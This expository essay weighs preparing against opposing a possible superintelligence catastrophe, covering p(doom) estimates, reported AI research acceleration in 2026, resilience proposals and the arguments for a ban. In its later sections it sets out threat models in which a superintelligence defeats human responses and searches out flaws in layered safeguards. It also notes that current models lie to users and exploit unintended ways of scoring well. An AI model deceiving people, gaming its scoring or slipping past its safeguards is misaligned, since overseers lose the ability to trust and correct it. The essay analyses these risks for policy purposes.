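# Preparing for the Singularity or Opposing It: Emergency Planning for Rare Catastrophes

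## The singularity, rare catastrophes and the choice between preparing and opposing

The singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines drive technological change that humans can no longer predict or control. Some people who expect it fear that it could kill most of humanity, or leave people with no further say in what happens to them. If they might be right, society can respond in three ways. It can prepare, which here means building plans, capacities and reserves in advance so that the catastrophe does less harm if it comes. It can oppose, which means acting to stop, forbid or long delay the machines that would cause the catastrophe. Or it can give the matter no more attention than other remote dangers get.

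### Singularity, superintelligence, intelligence explosion

The modern idea of the singularity goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), usually dated to 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

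The word "singularity" in its present sense comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed use of the idea to a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. The usual source for the idea is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", because minds greater than human ones would by then be driving progress. Vinge expected that within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. Besides computers, he considered three other routes: large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He held that if the singularity was possible, it would happen whatever governments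 did.

Vinge credited John von Neumann with an earlier use of the word "singularity", in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam recalled. But he thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, only faster, while Vinge himself saw superhuman minds as the defining feature.

People often use "superintelligence", "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" interchangeably. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI capability grows rapidly because AI systems improve their successors. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes it as a feedback loop in which AI designs better software, which makes AI more capable of improving software further. Chip design and chip production can feed similar loops. The singularity is a moment in human history, and whether it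 has arrived depends partly on how well people are keeping up.

Superintelligence and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Human researchers might reach superintelligence over decades without an explosion, or an explosion might stop for lack of hardware before it produced anything superintelligent. A ban on superintelligence and a speed limit on automated research therefore have different aims, and someone could sensibly want only one of them.

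### Lowering the probability and lowering the harm

Emergency managers commonly divide their work into four phases. Prevention and mitigation make a disaster less likely or limit in advance the damage it can do, for example by keeping houses off a flood plain. Preparedness also comes before the event and includes plans, training, stockpiles and exercises. Response is the work during and just after the event, such as rescuing people and restoring power. Recovery is the rebuilding, which can take years.

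Preparing for the singularity falls mostly under preparedness, but also includes the part of mitigation that limits damage. Its benefits come during the response and recovery phases. It includes resilience, the capacity of infrastructure and institutions to keep working through a shock or recover from it. Opposing the singularity falls entirely under prevention, which covers any measure that lowers the probability of the catastrophe. Work that makes AI systems safer is also prevention, but it does not stop anyone from building them.

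The expected loss from a harm is *p* × *H*, where *p* is its probability and *H* is its size. Opposing aims to reduce *p*, while preparing aims to reduce *H*.

Fire is an everyday example. Building codes require safe wiring, which makes fires less frequent, and towns pay for fire brigades to put out the fires that start anyway. In an invented case, a house has a 1% chance of a serious fire that would do £200,000 of damage, so the expected loss is £2,000. A code that halves the chance or a brigade that halves the damage would reduce the expected loss to £1,000, and both together would reduce it to £500.

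So the two can coexist, and towns have both. But the brigade saves £1,000 where there is no code and only £500 where there is one, so each measure reduces the value of the other, and a town with a fixed budget has to decide which to buy first. Fire is also a favourable example for preparation, because the brigade usually survives the fire. If a catastrophe destroyed or outwitted the responders, *H* would stay about the same however much anyone had spent on preparation.

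Fire codes also combine prevention with preparation. They regulate wiring to prevent fires, and they require fire doors and escape routes, which help only after a fire has started. Some AI measures serve both purposes too. A tested way to shut down a runaway system is part of an emergency plan, and it prevents the emergency if it works early enough.

Some of the best-known people in AI want both strategies at once. On 28 September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. A summary by GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, sets out what they ask of governments. One group of measures would constrain the explosion through safety requirements for continued development, a speed limit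 on the growth of capabilities, the option to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements to slow down if necessary. Another would prepare society with emergency response plans for major cyber and biological incidents, labour disruption, geopolitical instability, and loss of control over highly capable systems. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The paper's signatories also want auditors inside the companies, which would help with either aim. Speed limits and shutdown options are forms of prevention, though they fall short of the outright ban that some opponents seek.

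### Whether the catastrophe is rare

Planners use "rare" for events like great earthquakes and severe pandemics, which seldom happen but have happened often enough to leave a record. A catastrophe from superintelligence has no record from which to estimate a frequency. Calling it rare therefore means either that nothing like it has happened before, which is true but is little guide to the future, or that it is improbable, which is a contested judgement.

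A person's "p(doom)" is their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in the autumn of 2026, collected several. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Hinton 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, a founder of the company AMI Labs, thinks any figure is a wild guess but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

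A newer estimate comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of lectures from November, Christiano (2026) puts the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

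These numbers measure different things. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Christiano's figure depends on an assumption about how recklessly people behave, while most of the others don't specify one. All of them are personal judgements made without a shared method, and Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is reporting a gut feeling.

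The broadest survey to hand is one of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, before most of the developments described below. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build such systems, reports that 53% of respondents thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. The survey defined this as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, once AI does most research and development. In a separate question about catastrophe, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That wording alone could shift the result by 13 points suggests that people hold these views loosely.

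A 10% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, or one year in 285, which sounds like any other rare disaster. The same 10% spread over five years is about 2% a year. People who disagree about whether the catastrophe is "rare" may agree on its total probability and differ only about when it would happen.

The other concerns what the number is made of:

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, if superintelligence is built)

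Two people can both put the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence at 20% for different reasons. One might think superintelligence is certain to arrive and has a 20% chance of going wrong. The other might think it has a 40% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 50% chance of going wrong. The second person has far more reason to think that blocking construction is feasible, since they already think it may never happen. Opposing superintelligence aims to reduce the chance that it arrives, while safety research aims to reduce the chance that it goes wrong if it does. Preparing affects neither probability, only how bad the result would be.

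Most of these estimates are below 50%, so "unlikely" is a fair description. But very few are small enough to call negligible, and 10% is far above the probability of disasters usually called "rare". Such a probability does not by itself determine how much to budget.

### AI research by AI in late 2026

Much depends on how near the singularity is, and the evidence on that has changed quickly. The September paper relied partly on what the companies report. Anthropic said that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI said in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

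They argue that AI progress could accelerate out of control mainly because automation would add so many researchers. Only a few thousand people do frontier AI research. Software can be copied and run in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and these systems would then help build their own successors. Years of progress might take months. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports their caveats that hardware limits, the difficulty of fully automating the work, and diminishing returns to research could each slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. It also notes that the company scientists signed in a personal capacity.

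The most detailed outside check so far came in November from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff and to unreleased models' results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its conclusions. METR thinks that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

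The figure is uncertain because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest model made them up to twelve times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. A larger problem is that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details would help others go faster.

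Anthropic also changed its official position during the autumn on whether AI assistance had doubled the pace of capability progress, a threshold in its safety policy. Zinner (2026) traces the change in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. An amended share prospectus said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. The safety document for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model had not met it, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, a further amendment said that the company had met it, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Citing Anthropic as having found no sustained doubling is therefore out of date, though the new determination is partly a forecast. METR had earlier agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the company's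 mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Doubling the pace of AI progress would fit twelve months of progress into six, which is still far from an explosion. Fitting a year into a month would take a factor of twelve. An explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing, which happens if each improvement in AI shortens the wait for the next. If the remaining problems get harder just as fast, progress settles at a faster but steady pace. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would halt further progress over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident, and its view of them changed several times during the work. As of 30 November, Amodei's position was that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future", as quoted in Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

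Observers still disagree about where this trend leads, and participants discussed the disagreement at a workshop hosted in July 2025 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some observers expect automated research to lead to rapid acceleration and to weaken people's ability to understand and control AI, while others see AI in the laboratory as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Academic researchers tend to be more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see more of the evidence but also have more at stake.

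People disagree about whether to prepare for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence even if it is unlikely, oppose the creation of superintelligence, or give the matter no special priority. They differ on how much weight to give a small probability of an enormous loss, what past disaster planning has achieved, and whether any plan could work against a superintelligence. They also disagree about whether preparing makes the catastrophe more likely, and whether anyone can stop superintelligence from being developed.

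## The case for preparing even if the catastrophe is unlikely

People who think a catastrophe from superintelligence is unlikely can still want to prepare for one, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. They argue that the harm would be very large, that preparation takes years, so a crisis would leave no time to start, and that the cost of preparing needlessly is limited.

If the worst outcomes are the deaths of most people or a permanent loss of control over society, even a small probability of them means a large expected loss. How much spending that would justify depends on how one values lives and small risks, which is itself disputed.

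Preparation is slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that countries can take years to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution, and that advanced AI would not necessarily speed this up much. Procedures can cause delays even in an emergency. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator met to consider emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

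A crisis can also move too fast for anyone to prepare once it has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

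Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, draw a similar lesson from three American presidencies. The September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a president's foreign policy. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest versions of them and had to improvise. The examples are somewhat selective because they omit foreseeable shocks that never came, for which any plans would have gone unused. Their advice is also milder than their title suggests. They want national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans whether they expect much or little from AI.

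The last step in the argument is that preparing unnecessarily wastes the resources spent, while failing to prepare for a catastrophe that does come could cause a permanent loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much useful preparation wastes little if it is never needed. One example is an "if-then commitment", in which a developer promises to put certain safeguards in place if tests reveal a dangerous capability. Until that happens, the developer mainly has to design and run the tests. Waiting for certainty would save little and might leave it too late to prepare at all.

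The whole argument fits into one inequality. Preparing is worth its cost when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

where *p* and *H* are the probability and size of the harm, as before, *r* is the share of that harm that preparation would remove, and *C* is the cost. The four steps say that *H* is large, that *C* is limited, and that people have to spend *C* early. None of them shows that *r* is above zero, and against a superintelligence that could outwit the responders it might not be. The argument also assumes that preparing does not itself raise *p*.

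Uncertainty about exactly what is coming is a weak argument against preparing. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, borrows its approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts routinely prepare for threats whose form and timing they don't know. CNAS (2025), a Washington defence policy think tank, likewise holds that policymakers should guard against the worst outcomes even if they are unsure whether machines smarter than people are possible.

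### Murphy's law

The popular version of the argument is Murphy's law, the saying that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. People usually trace the name to tests in 1949 at what is now Edwards Air Force Base in California. John Paul Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, was using a rocket sled to find out how much sudden deceleration a human body could stand. Captain Edward Murphy, an engineer from another base, supplied gauges to measure the force on the harness, but they didn't work because someone had wired them wrongly.

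Meaningful Maths' *Murphy’s Law* (2023), a teaching resource, reprints an account by the project manager at Northrop, the aircraft company that did the work. In this account, Murphy said of the technician responsible, "If there is any way to do it wrong, he will", and the manager turned the remark into a law and named it after Murphy. Murphy's son remembered the words differently. Spark investigated the competing stories in *The Fastest Man on Earth* and gave up on finding a definitive one.

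Stapp introduced the law to the public at a press conference. When asked why the tests had not seriously injured anyone, he said his team always took Murphy's law into account, meaning that they thought through everything that could go wrong before a test and acted to counter it. So almost from the start, the law has been both a prediction of failure, as in Murphy's complaint, and a rule for designers, as in Stapp's version.

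As a prediction about one event, Murphy's law is plainly false, because plenty of things that could go wrong don't. It comes close to the truth when there are many chances for failure. Suppose that something fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the odds in the next. The chance of getting through one trial safely is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* trials in a row is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

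P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the chance of a failure is *p* each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one failure in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For any *p* above zero, this approaches 1 as *n* grows. With a 1% chance each year, the chance of at least one failure in thirty years is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%, and it passes 50% after 69 years. With a 0.1% chance each year, it is about 3% over thirty years and takes 693 years to pass 50%. A city on a flood plain should think about floods this way, since every year brings another chance of one.

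The formula is much less useful for superintelligence. If the dangerous step happens only once, *n* is 1 and the formula just returns *p*. Even if many companies build such systems, the trials would probably not be independent. Suppose, for illustration, that every developer controls its systems by the same method, and that there is a 10% chance that this method would not work on superintelligence. For thirty systems, the formula gives a 96% chance of at least one catastrophe. But the method would either work on all thirty or fail on all thirty, so the true figure is still 10%. The real situation probably lies between these extremes. Developers copy much, but not all, of what others do, so further attempts add some risk, but we can't use the formula to calculate how much.

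Smaller AI accidents fit the formula better. Companies run so many AI systems, in such different settings, that even a rare fault will eventually do damage somewhere. In the talk *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Maharaj (2025), an AI researcher with a background in ecology, recalls that in 2016 she might have thought it possible to avoid every AI disaster. She now finds that idea naive and expects disasters to happen.

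The design rule does not depend on repetition. Designers who follow it assume that the failure will happen and look for ways to limit the damage. Stapp's own work is an example. Google Arts & Culture's *Record-Breaking Rocket Sled Created Modern Safety Standards* credits his data with stronger seats for jet pilots and better seat belts for cars. A seat belt does not prevent a crash, but it makes sense to wear one even on a single journey that will almost certainly end safely. The rule does not help designers decide which of countless imaginable failures to plan for, or how much to spend.

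Maharaj applies the rule to AI. She wants everyone from individuals to countries to maintain working human backups for tasks they hand over to machines, along with warning systems, drills and quarantine procedures. She puts backups before off switches because an organisation that can't function without its AI would lose too much economically to switch it off, however good the switch is. She also chose measures that carry little risk of their own, because she thinks much of the research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable.

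### Measures that pay off either way

Governments deciding whether to prepare face experts who contradict one another. Some specialists think the singularity is imminent, while others dismiss it as science fiction. Edward Rubin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, starts from this problem in *Beneficial Precaution* (2020). He observes that research in most technical fields has become largely incomprehensible to outsiders, so policymakers can't judge for themselves who is right.

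Rubin uses "singularity" to mean the point at which machines design, build and operate other machines. If it arrives and nobody has prepared, he expects inequality to grow exponentially and much of the workforce to become unemployable, with enough social disruption to destroy democracy. If the sceptics are right that it won't arrive, no preparation is needed. He therefore recommends measures that would reduce the harm if the singularity came, and would bring immediate benefits, or at worst minor drawbacks, if it didn't.

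Such a rule avoids the argument over probabilities. Suppose that a training programme costs £10 million and brings £12 million of benefits in an ordinary economy. If it would be worth at least as much after a singularity, it is a good investment whether the chance of a singularity is 1% or 90%. But a bunker that is useless in ordinary times is worth building only if the catastrophe is likely enough, so the people deciding have to agree on a probability.

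Rubin's rule, which is to ask what each measure would be worth if the danger turned out to be imaginary, is also more definite than the usual precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the 1992 Rio Declaration as a standard example. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty about serious or irreversible damage does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against it. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* considers whether such a principle would help with AI, and cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's complaint that it is "hopelessly vague" about how much precaution to take.

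He supports it with the example of climate change, on which he says technical specialists disagreed for roughly three decades. During that time, governments could have invested in renewable energy, public transport and buildings that manage their own energy use. These investments would have reduced the harm if the warnings were right and been useful even if they were wrong.

His proposals for the singularity follow the same pattern. He wants comprehensive retraining to move unemployed workers into service jobs, and schools that prepare people for leisure as well as for a trade. He also wants more money for the arts and other fulfilling pursuits, so that people have something worth doing if paid work disappears.

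The climate comparison is useful but has an important limit. Renewable energy helps prevent warming by cutting the emissions that cause it, whereas retraining and arts funding have no effect on whether machines start designing and building other machines. They only make the economic and political catastrophe that Rubin describes easier to live with, and they would do almost nothing against AI systems that people could no longer control.

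Retraining also has a weakness, which applying Rubin's rule should reveal. If machines take over service work too, workers who moved into it will have gained a few years at most. The programme might still be worth its cost in those years, but that would make it a good employment policy with little value as preparation. More generally, the measures that pass the test most easily are those a sensible government would adopt without ever hearing of the singularity. The singularity adds a reason to adopt them sooner or on a larger scale. The rule is therefore a good starting point, especially when nobody agrees on the odds, but it leaves out anything expensive that would help only in the catastrophe itself.

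### What cannot wait for better AI

Some people who take superintelligence very seriously think the only preparation needed is work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend for them. They argue that if alignment fails, a superintelligence will take over and no other plan will matter, and that if it succeeds, the superintelligence can solve the remaining problems far better than people can today.

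MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, paying people to search harder by hand now has limited value. They also see little reason to prepare in detail for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion, though they would like a few people to become experts in it.

The research group Forethought forecasts a century of technological progress in a decade, possibly starting before 2030. It expects that new weapons, new ways to seize power and new legal questions would then arrive within years of one another, some of them before any AI able to deal with them. For instance, a small group might use moderately capable AI to take control of a country. A wiser AI developed later could not easily undo this, because the group would control that AI too.

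Other opportunities would disappear along the way, including the chance for the United States and China to agree to share power and resources. Neither country yet knows which will reach superintelligence first. Suppose one of them has a 20% chance of winning everything. A guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources has the same expected value without the risk of ending up with nothing, so a cautious government should prefer the guarantee. Both sides could have reason to sign such a deal now, but once one has won, it gains nothing by sharing. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make such promises credible.

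Rules made now may also last a long time. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. If an intelligence explosion suddenly made asteroids and other planets worth fighting over, governments might have to rely on the agreements they already had.

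Some of their proposals are fairly modest. Governments could train civil servants to use advanced AI and remove rules that stop them from using it on sensitive work. Developers could build tools that check arguments or make forecasts, so that leaders come to trust them before a crisis. Governments could also agree in advance on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without an agreed trigger, a series of small advances might never convince everyone that something serious had begun. Judging by Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026, which measures something a little different, there may not be long left to agree on one.

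"Preparing" in their paper includes slowing the intelligence explosion, which most people would call prevention. It also includes starting the explosion earlier, on the theory that if developers use up the easy software improvements now, fewer will remain to fuel a sudden jump later. Anyone who wants to stop superintelligence would think that makes matters worse.

Their claim that preparation is cheap is also truer of some proposals than of others. Agreeing on a trigger costs very little, but spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries, which they also suggest, would cost a great deal. They themselves think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, and they offer the low cost of preparing as an argument for readers who doubt that. Their strongest point, which doesn't depend on the probability, is that some useful steps are possible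 only in advance, so waiting for better AI means giving them up.

### Riding it out

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the race between countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is itself dangerous. They write for RAND, an American policy research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If governments believe that the first country to build it will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, they have strong reason to race, and perhaps to attack a rival that is about to win.

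In their "AGI Rideout" strategy, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win this race or to restrict the pace of AI. It is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A country that can ride out a first nuclear strike and still retaliate gives its enemy little reason to strike, and has less reason to fire in a panic itself. Similarly, a country confident that it could survive a rival's AI breakthrough would be under less pressure to risk a war to prevent it.

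Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND essay, also recommends resilience, but combines it with mutual restraint and assurances between the rivals. Those need the other side's cooperation, whereas a country can make itself resilient on its own, which is an advantage of the Rideout strategy when relations are bad. But the strategy doesn't slow anyone down, so the chance of building an uncontrollable system stays roughly the same. Deterrence is also of doubtful use against such a system, which might have nothing comparable to the cities and armies that a government fears losing. Resilient infrastructure could still help if people kept control of it.

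In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also published by RAND, Brian Jackson (2026) appeals more directly to self-interest, arguing that countries and companies that cope well with AI accidents will outcompete those that don't. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly linked that there is little time to catch an error. Jackson expects AI agents, which act without waiting for a person to approve each step, to make such systems faster and harder to predict. Many companies don't seem ready for this, and he cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

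Jackson compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and using it afterwards to a marathon. Winning the sprint starts a stream of benefits, but also of costs from accidents, misuse and disruption. The long-run result depends on the difference between them. He sketches four futures, ranging from occasional small accidents to damage that far outweighs the benefits, and leaves out human extinction. In the two middle futures, where costs and benefits are nearly equal, a runner-up whose costs are only 5% lower eventually overtakes the winner of the sprint.

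Suppose that AI brings the leading country benefits of 100 a year and costs of 95, for a net gain of 5. A rival with the same benefits and 5% lower costs has costs of 90.25 and gains 9.75, almost twice as much. If the leader started three years earlier, the rival's total gain catches up a little over six years after the leader began. If the leader's costs are 102 instead, it loses 2 a year, while the rival, with costs of 96.9, gains 3.1.

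The result depends heavily on costs being close to benefits. If costs are only 10 against the same benefits of 100, a 5% saving on costs adds only 0.5 a year to a net gain of 90, and the rival needs more than 500 years to make up a three-year delay. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in the milder futures. His example also assumes that the latecomer gets the same benefits as the leader and that costs stay constant. But the leader might use its head start to lock rivals out, or might learn from its early accidents and reduce its costs.

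Many of the measures he recommends are routine engineering. Companies can limit what an AI agent is allowed to do and how fast it can act, so that a mistake produces one wrong order for parts instead of thousands. Power and telephone companies can keep older or manual controls working in case they can no longer trust the AI. Data centres can develop ways to isolate one misbehaving system without shutting down all their other customers. These measures pass Rubin's test fairly well, because they would save enough money by limiting the damage from ordinary accidents to cover their cost even if superintelligence never arrived.

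But self-interest alone might produce too little resilience, a concern Jackson draws from research on terrorism after 2001. When companies depend on one another's systems, a careless firm can harm a careful one, so each may decide that protection isn't worth buying unless everyone else buys it too. Jackson suggests that firms would have to work together or that governments would have to take the lead.

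Households can prepare on a small scale. Jackson suggests keeping some money in an account that no AI agent can reach, minimizing agents' access to finances and personal data, and checking an AI's advice with a trusted person or institution before any serious decision. It also makes sense to use a different password for every account, keep backups, and agree with relatives that nobody sends money after an urgent call without checking through another channel, since AI can imitate a familiar voice. Food, water and medicine for a week or two would help in a long power cut, whether an AI system or a storm caused it. These measures cost perhaps a few hundred pounds in total and would help in serious but survivable disasters. They would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that set out to kill everybody, and a bunker, though more expensive, probably wouldn't either.

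## The case for opposing the singularity instead

Backup controls, stored food and separate passwords all assume that people can still act once the trouble has started. Opponents of the singularity think a superintelligence with the wrong aims would take that ability away, so the only protection is not to build one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If developers build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, its aims will probably conflict with human survival.
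2. A superintelligence with such aims would defeat any response that people could mount.
3. People could not recover from that defeat, so the first failure could be the last.
4. Therefore, only not building a superintelligence protects anyone.

The claim that preparation is futile rests on the premise that a superintelligence would defeat any response. If so, *r*, the share of the harm that preparation would remove, is zero in the inequality *p* × *r* × *H* > *C*. The left-hand side is then zero however large *H* is, so even the prospect of everyone dying would not justify spending a pound on emergency plans. The other premises, that dangerous aims are likely and that the loss would be permanent, raise *p* and *H* respectively, which makes preparation more valuable if it works at all. Someone who accepts those two premises but thinks people could contain or outlast a hostile system should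 want both a ban and an emergency plan.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, defend most of this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect training to produce dangerous aims because engineers don't write an AI system's behaviour line by line. Instead, an automated process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read from those numbers why it made a choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Current models already lie to users and exploit unintended ways of scoring well, despite their developers' efforts. This is good evidence that today's methods don't reliably produce the intended aims. It is weaker evidence that a far more capable system would have aims that lead it to kill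 people, and Scher and colleagues claim only to show that success is far from guaranteed.

They also consider the suggestion that society should build defences and adapt, as it does with most dangerous technologies. They call this a noble aim but think it would fail. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, are cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have the advantage at first, for example before anyone has secured every power grid against AI hackers. A superintelligence might also invent technologies nobody has planned for, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology would be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

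That may be right, but preparation could still help against a weapon that nobody can block. A pathogen might get past every defence and still leave survivors, and their number could depend on stockpiles and isolation. Preparation is worthless only if the attacker keeps going until nobody is left, adapting to whatever the survivors do. So the claim that preparation is futile depends on a determined and very capable adversary rather than on terrible weapons.

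The case for opposition is also narrower than it sounds. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-driven economic upheaval, wars and terrorism, and they reserve the word "irreversible" for AI systems that permanently disempower people. Opponents can therefore support preparation for any less severe outcome. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposed agreement lists stronger infrastructure among the things the world could work on during a ban.

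### Murphy's law against a cleverer adversary

John Paul Stapp's rocket sled team assumed that whatever could fail would fail, and then took steps to counter it. Opponents of the singularity start from the same assumption but conclude that no such steps would be enough, because an intelligent adversary, unlike a rocket sled, searches for weak points in the safeguards.

Opponents say that estimates of accident risk are a poor guide to planning against a superintelligence, which would search for weaknesses rather than hit them by chance. If one of a building's 1,000 doors is unlocked, a visitor who tries one at random has a 0.1% chance of getting in, but a burglar who tries them all is certain to get in. On this view, a superintelligence would be like a burglar who also knows about doors the architect has forgotten.

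The usual defence against accidents is to add layers of safeguards. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and fail independently, all three fail only one time in a million. An adversary who can find and exploit the flaw in each safeguard gets through every time, so that figure doesn't apply. Only a safeguard without an exploitable flaw would stop such an adversary, and nobody could be sure of having built one, because the people testing it would be less clever than the attacker.

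This is a good reason to distrust low failure rates that come from ordinary testing. But it applies only once a hostile superintelligence exists, and doesn't help estimate how likely developers are to create one. Some opponents extend it to training by pointing out that only a tiny fraction of possible aims would be safe. But developers are trying to produce safe aims rather than choosing at random, and they can correct a system with bad aims while it is still too weak to do much harm. Opponents reply that developers have not managed this reliably even with weak systems, and that the first system able to take over must already have the right aims. The two sides then disagree about whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones, and Murphy's law can't settle that question.

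### Relinquishment and its successors

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for opposition. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) traces his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to become robots or merge with them. Joy feared genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules) because all three could produce things that copy themselves. A single one could then become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, but he thought small groups would be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone.

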